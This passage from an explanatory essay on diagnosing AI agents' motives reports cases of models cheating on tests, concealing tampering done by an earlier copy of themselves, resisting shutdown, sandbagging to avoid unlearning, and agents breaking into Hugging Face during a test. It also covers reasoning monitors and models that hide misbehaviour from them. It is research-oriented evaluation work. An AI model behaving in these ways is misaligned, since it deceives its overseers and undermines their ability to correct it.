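Making the tenth test worth no points may also calm the agent, because it no longer loses points by failing. If cheating then falls from 60 to 10 per cent, the agent may have valued the points or may have been desperate about losing them. Steering changed Claude's preferences, so an evaluator who steers an agent to calm it might also change what it values.

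To separate the two, the evaluator has to vary the points and the state independently. One way is to steer the agent so that its "desperate" reading stays the same whether or not the tenth test carries points. The table gives invented cheating rates for the four combinations.

| What causes the cheating | Points, high reading | Points, low reading | No points, high reading | No points, low reading |
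|---|---|---|---|---|
| The score alone | 60% | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| The state alone | 60% | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| The score and the state, each adding its own effect | 60% | 35% | 35% | 10% |
| Only the two together | 60% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

An evaluator who removes the points and unknowingly calms the agent has compared only the first and last conditions. Cheating falls from 60 to 10 per cent between these conditions in every row, so the result doesn't favour any explanation. Only the two middle conditions distinguish the explanations. Adding the third change, telling the agent that nobody needs the tenth test, would make eight conditions.

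Each condition needs enough runs. With 20 runs in each, a gap between 60 and 35 per cent is only about 1.6 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. With 100 runs in each, it is about 3.7 times. The rates must also be far enough from 0 and 100 per cent to rise or fall. The steering that took Claude's cheating to 0 or 100 per cent would be too strong here, because a change in the points could then make no visible difference. Gerson and Aditya had a similar problem when they removed the option of buying a hint, because the models then cheated either almost always or almost never.

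An experimental change can easily have a second effect. When Aditya and Gerson presented the secret-number task as a casual game instead of a serious assessment, cheating fell from 76.8 to 56.5 per cent, apparently because the stakes were lower. The model's reasoning showed that the casual version also encouraged it to treat the task as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which probably made cheating more likely. Lower stakes alone may therefore have reduced cheating by more than the observed 20 points.

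A strong cause can also hide the effect of a weaker one. In another test by Aditya and Gerson, Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email to investors for a company whose main client was using its product to watch an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model disclosed this in 65 per cent of runs. Changing the country to Sweden reduced the rate only to 59 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. After they removed several other reasons for concern, the same change reduced the rate from 19 to 3 per cent.

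They also tested a case that resembles an inherited intention, varying who a note came from and the motive for the tampering it described. DeepSeek R1 found the note, which was about a test that someone had made too easy, and then had to say whether it had noticed anything suspicious. When the motive was to keep AI out of autonomous weapons, R1 concealed the tampering in 46.9 per cent of runs if the note came from an earlier copy of itself, but in only 7.4 per cent if it came from a whistleblowing developer. When the earlier copy had tampered for fun, R1 concealed it in one of 86 runs.

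Aditya and Gerson conclude that R1 mainly wanted to be consistent with its earlier copy. If R1's main motive had been to keep AI out of weapons, the developer's note should have worked nearly as well. R1 acted more as if it had already made the decision. Concealment fell sharply when the note instead expressed doubt and left the decision to R1, as one would expect if R1 had been keeping to a decision. However, the original note had also asked for R1's understanding, which may have encouraged it to conceal the tampering.

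Telling a model about an event may not have the same effect as letting it happen. In the noughts-and-crosses study, o3 bought more hints and cheated more after it had played and lost a practice game. When the prompt only said that it had lost one, its behaviour hardly changed. Playing may have given o3 a better idea of how strong the opponent was, or it may have produced something like frustration. The evaluator should therefore test the coding agent both by telling it that the tenth test is gone from the specification and by removing the test and letting the agent find out for itself.

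### Whether models resisted shutdown to survive

In 2025, researchers disagreed about a fault that seemed to come from a survival motive. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the instructions told them to comply, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time when the instructions also told it to comply even if this interrupted its task, but only 2 per cent of the time when they gave shutdown priority over everything else.

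Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda proposed a simpler explanation in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. The models were told both to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing, and it wasn't clear which instruction took priority. The researchers ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition. The table shows how often the model complied immediately.

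| Condition | The model faces shutdown | It also faces being wiped and replaced |
|---|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% | Not reported |
| An instruction to comply | 84% | Not reported |
| An instruction that shutdown comes first | 100% | 100% |
| Shutdown after the model has finished its task | 100% | Not reported |

These rates aren't directly comparable with Palisade's, because Google DeepMind counted any delay as a failure to comply, while Palisade counted only successful resistance. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied in all 500 runs of each version with clear priorities.

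Unclear priority is a problem of when to drop an intention. The model has taken on the job of submitting its answers but has not been told whether a shutdown notice cancels that job. A single-minded agent would try to finish anyway. The clearer instruction told the model when to stop. It also explained how to comply, which Gemini had sometimes misunderstood, so that explanation may account for part of the rise from 84 to 100 per cent.

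The strongest evidence against a survival motive is that Gemini always complied after finishing its task. An agent that valued survival for its own sake would lose just as much from being shut down after the task as during it. The threat of being wiped is weaker evidence, because the researchers added it only where compliance was already 100 per cent. A mild survival motive that gave way to explicit instructions would not have shown up. Adding the threat in the condition with 84 per cent compliance would be a better test, because a mild motive could lower the rate there. The test would also work only if Gemini treated the threat as real. In 89 per cent of the runs in that condition where Gemini didn't comply at once, it raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge.

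A reader of the post objected that clear instructions may outweigh a model's reasons for avoiding shutdown without removing them. The model could still recognise that staying on helps it reach its goals, and this reasoning might become stronger in future models. In reply, one of the researchers distinguished a reason to stay on for the current task from a general tendency towards self-preservation that comes from training. He thought the results showed only the first, though they didn't rule out the second. By the definitions used for the robot, avoiding shutdown to finish a task is still a motive, but it should disappear when the task ends.

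According to Thorstad, Palisade concluded that resistance can arise in some leading models and be hard to eliminate. This conclusion doesn't depend on a survival motive either, and Grok 4's results support it. Thorstad objects that most of the remaining resistance came from Grok 4, in a single kind of task where nothing serious was at stake.

Grok 4's 67 per cent doesn't prove that it had a survival motive, because an instruction that looks clear to a person may be unclear to a model. Gerson and Aditya, in *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives*, describe a maths test in which models read that a score above 50 per cent would lead to "unlearning" instead of deployment. DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly in 60.5 per cent of runs. Its reasoning suggested that it thought the user wanted a low score, and when the researchers made the user's intention clearer in several ways,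 the rate fell to 4.2 per cent. For o3 it fell from 31.6 per cent to zero. But when they added only one sentence, saying that the test was meant to measure R1's maximum ability, R1's rate was still 34.9 per cent. R1 often acknowledged the sentence and then gave reasons to disregard it.

### Evidence of a motive in a real incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scorer worked, not to steal answers. The agents' reasoning and messages to each other supported this, and many were already confident that their tasks were impossible,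 so legitimate solutions would not have helped them. Some also risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, which is hard to explain if each agent valued only its own score. This is good evidence of the agents' aims, though unreliable AI agents did much of the analysis and the records were incomplete. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

### What to record and how to fix the fault

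An investigator can do much more if the agent's developers have kept the right records. The table lists what they should keep for each state, with a remedy for the coding agent.

| State | What to record | Remedy if this state caused the cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | What each outcome was worth, which instructions took priority, and what the agent chose when the price changed | Stop rewarding the cheat, and give credit for reporting that the test is impossible |
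| Emotion | Emotion readings before each action, the events that changed them, and how long the change lasted | Limit the number of failed attempts, and let the agent stop and ask for help |
| Intention | When the agent adopted the plan, why, which beliefs it depends on, and when the agent should drop it | Make the agent check its reason again, and correct its commitment rule |

The agent's own explanations are worth recording, but they are a poor substitute for tests. When Kimi K2.5 had to justify its changes to the investor email, it mentioned protecting investors and obeying the law more often than ethical concerns. Yet removing the ethical problem had the largest effect on disclosure, reducing it from 65 to 35 per cent. When Aditya and Gerson instead asked the model to rank its motives, it put human rights first, which agrees better with the experiment.

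The developers also need training records. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation should examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned fix addresses the cause. If training rewarded the coding agent whenever a faulty test passed, changing the points for one task would not remove that cause.

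The wrong remedy can also appear to work for a while. A limit of three attempts might stop a score-seeking agent from cheating on the fourth, but the agent could learn to cheat on the first. Steering an agent towards "calm" might reduce cheating whatever its cause, but in Claude it also increased flattery. A developer who used steering would still need to find out why the state arose.

Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes a remedy specifically for score-seeking. Developers would train a model so that, if it exploited its scoring at all, it would do so because it wanted a high score under whatever rules it believed were in force. When the model was in use, they would promise it the maximum score as long as it didn't behave dangerously. If the model believed the promise, it would have nothing to gain by cheating. The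 promise would do little to correct an agent whose fault was that it kept following a lapsed plan.

A score motive may also be harder to remove if the model wants the score only as a means to something else. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* says that training such a model may change its beliefs about its graders without changing its values. It also says that today's models are more likely to want the grader's approval for its own sake. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator could offer the agent its other goal directly and check whether it still works for the score.

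Training away the signs of an emotion may leave the underlying state in place. If the coding agent writes in capitals and complains before it cheats, developers could penalise that text until it stops. But Claude's cheating under "desperate" steering showed that the state can be present even when the text is calm. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues raise a similar concern about models learning to hide misbehaviour in their written reasoning in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*.

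To check for this, a developer could give the agent the same impossible tests before and after training and compare its text, its emotion readings and its rate of cheating. If the complaints disappear but the "desperate" reading still rises with each failure and the agent cheats as often as before, the training has only made the state harder to notice. Training might also have changed how the model represents the state, so a lower reading alone wouldn't show that the state had weakened. The developer should find the emotion vectors again in the trained model before relying on the comparison.
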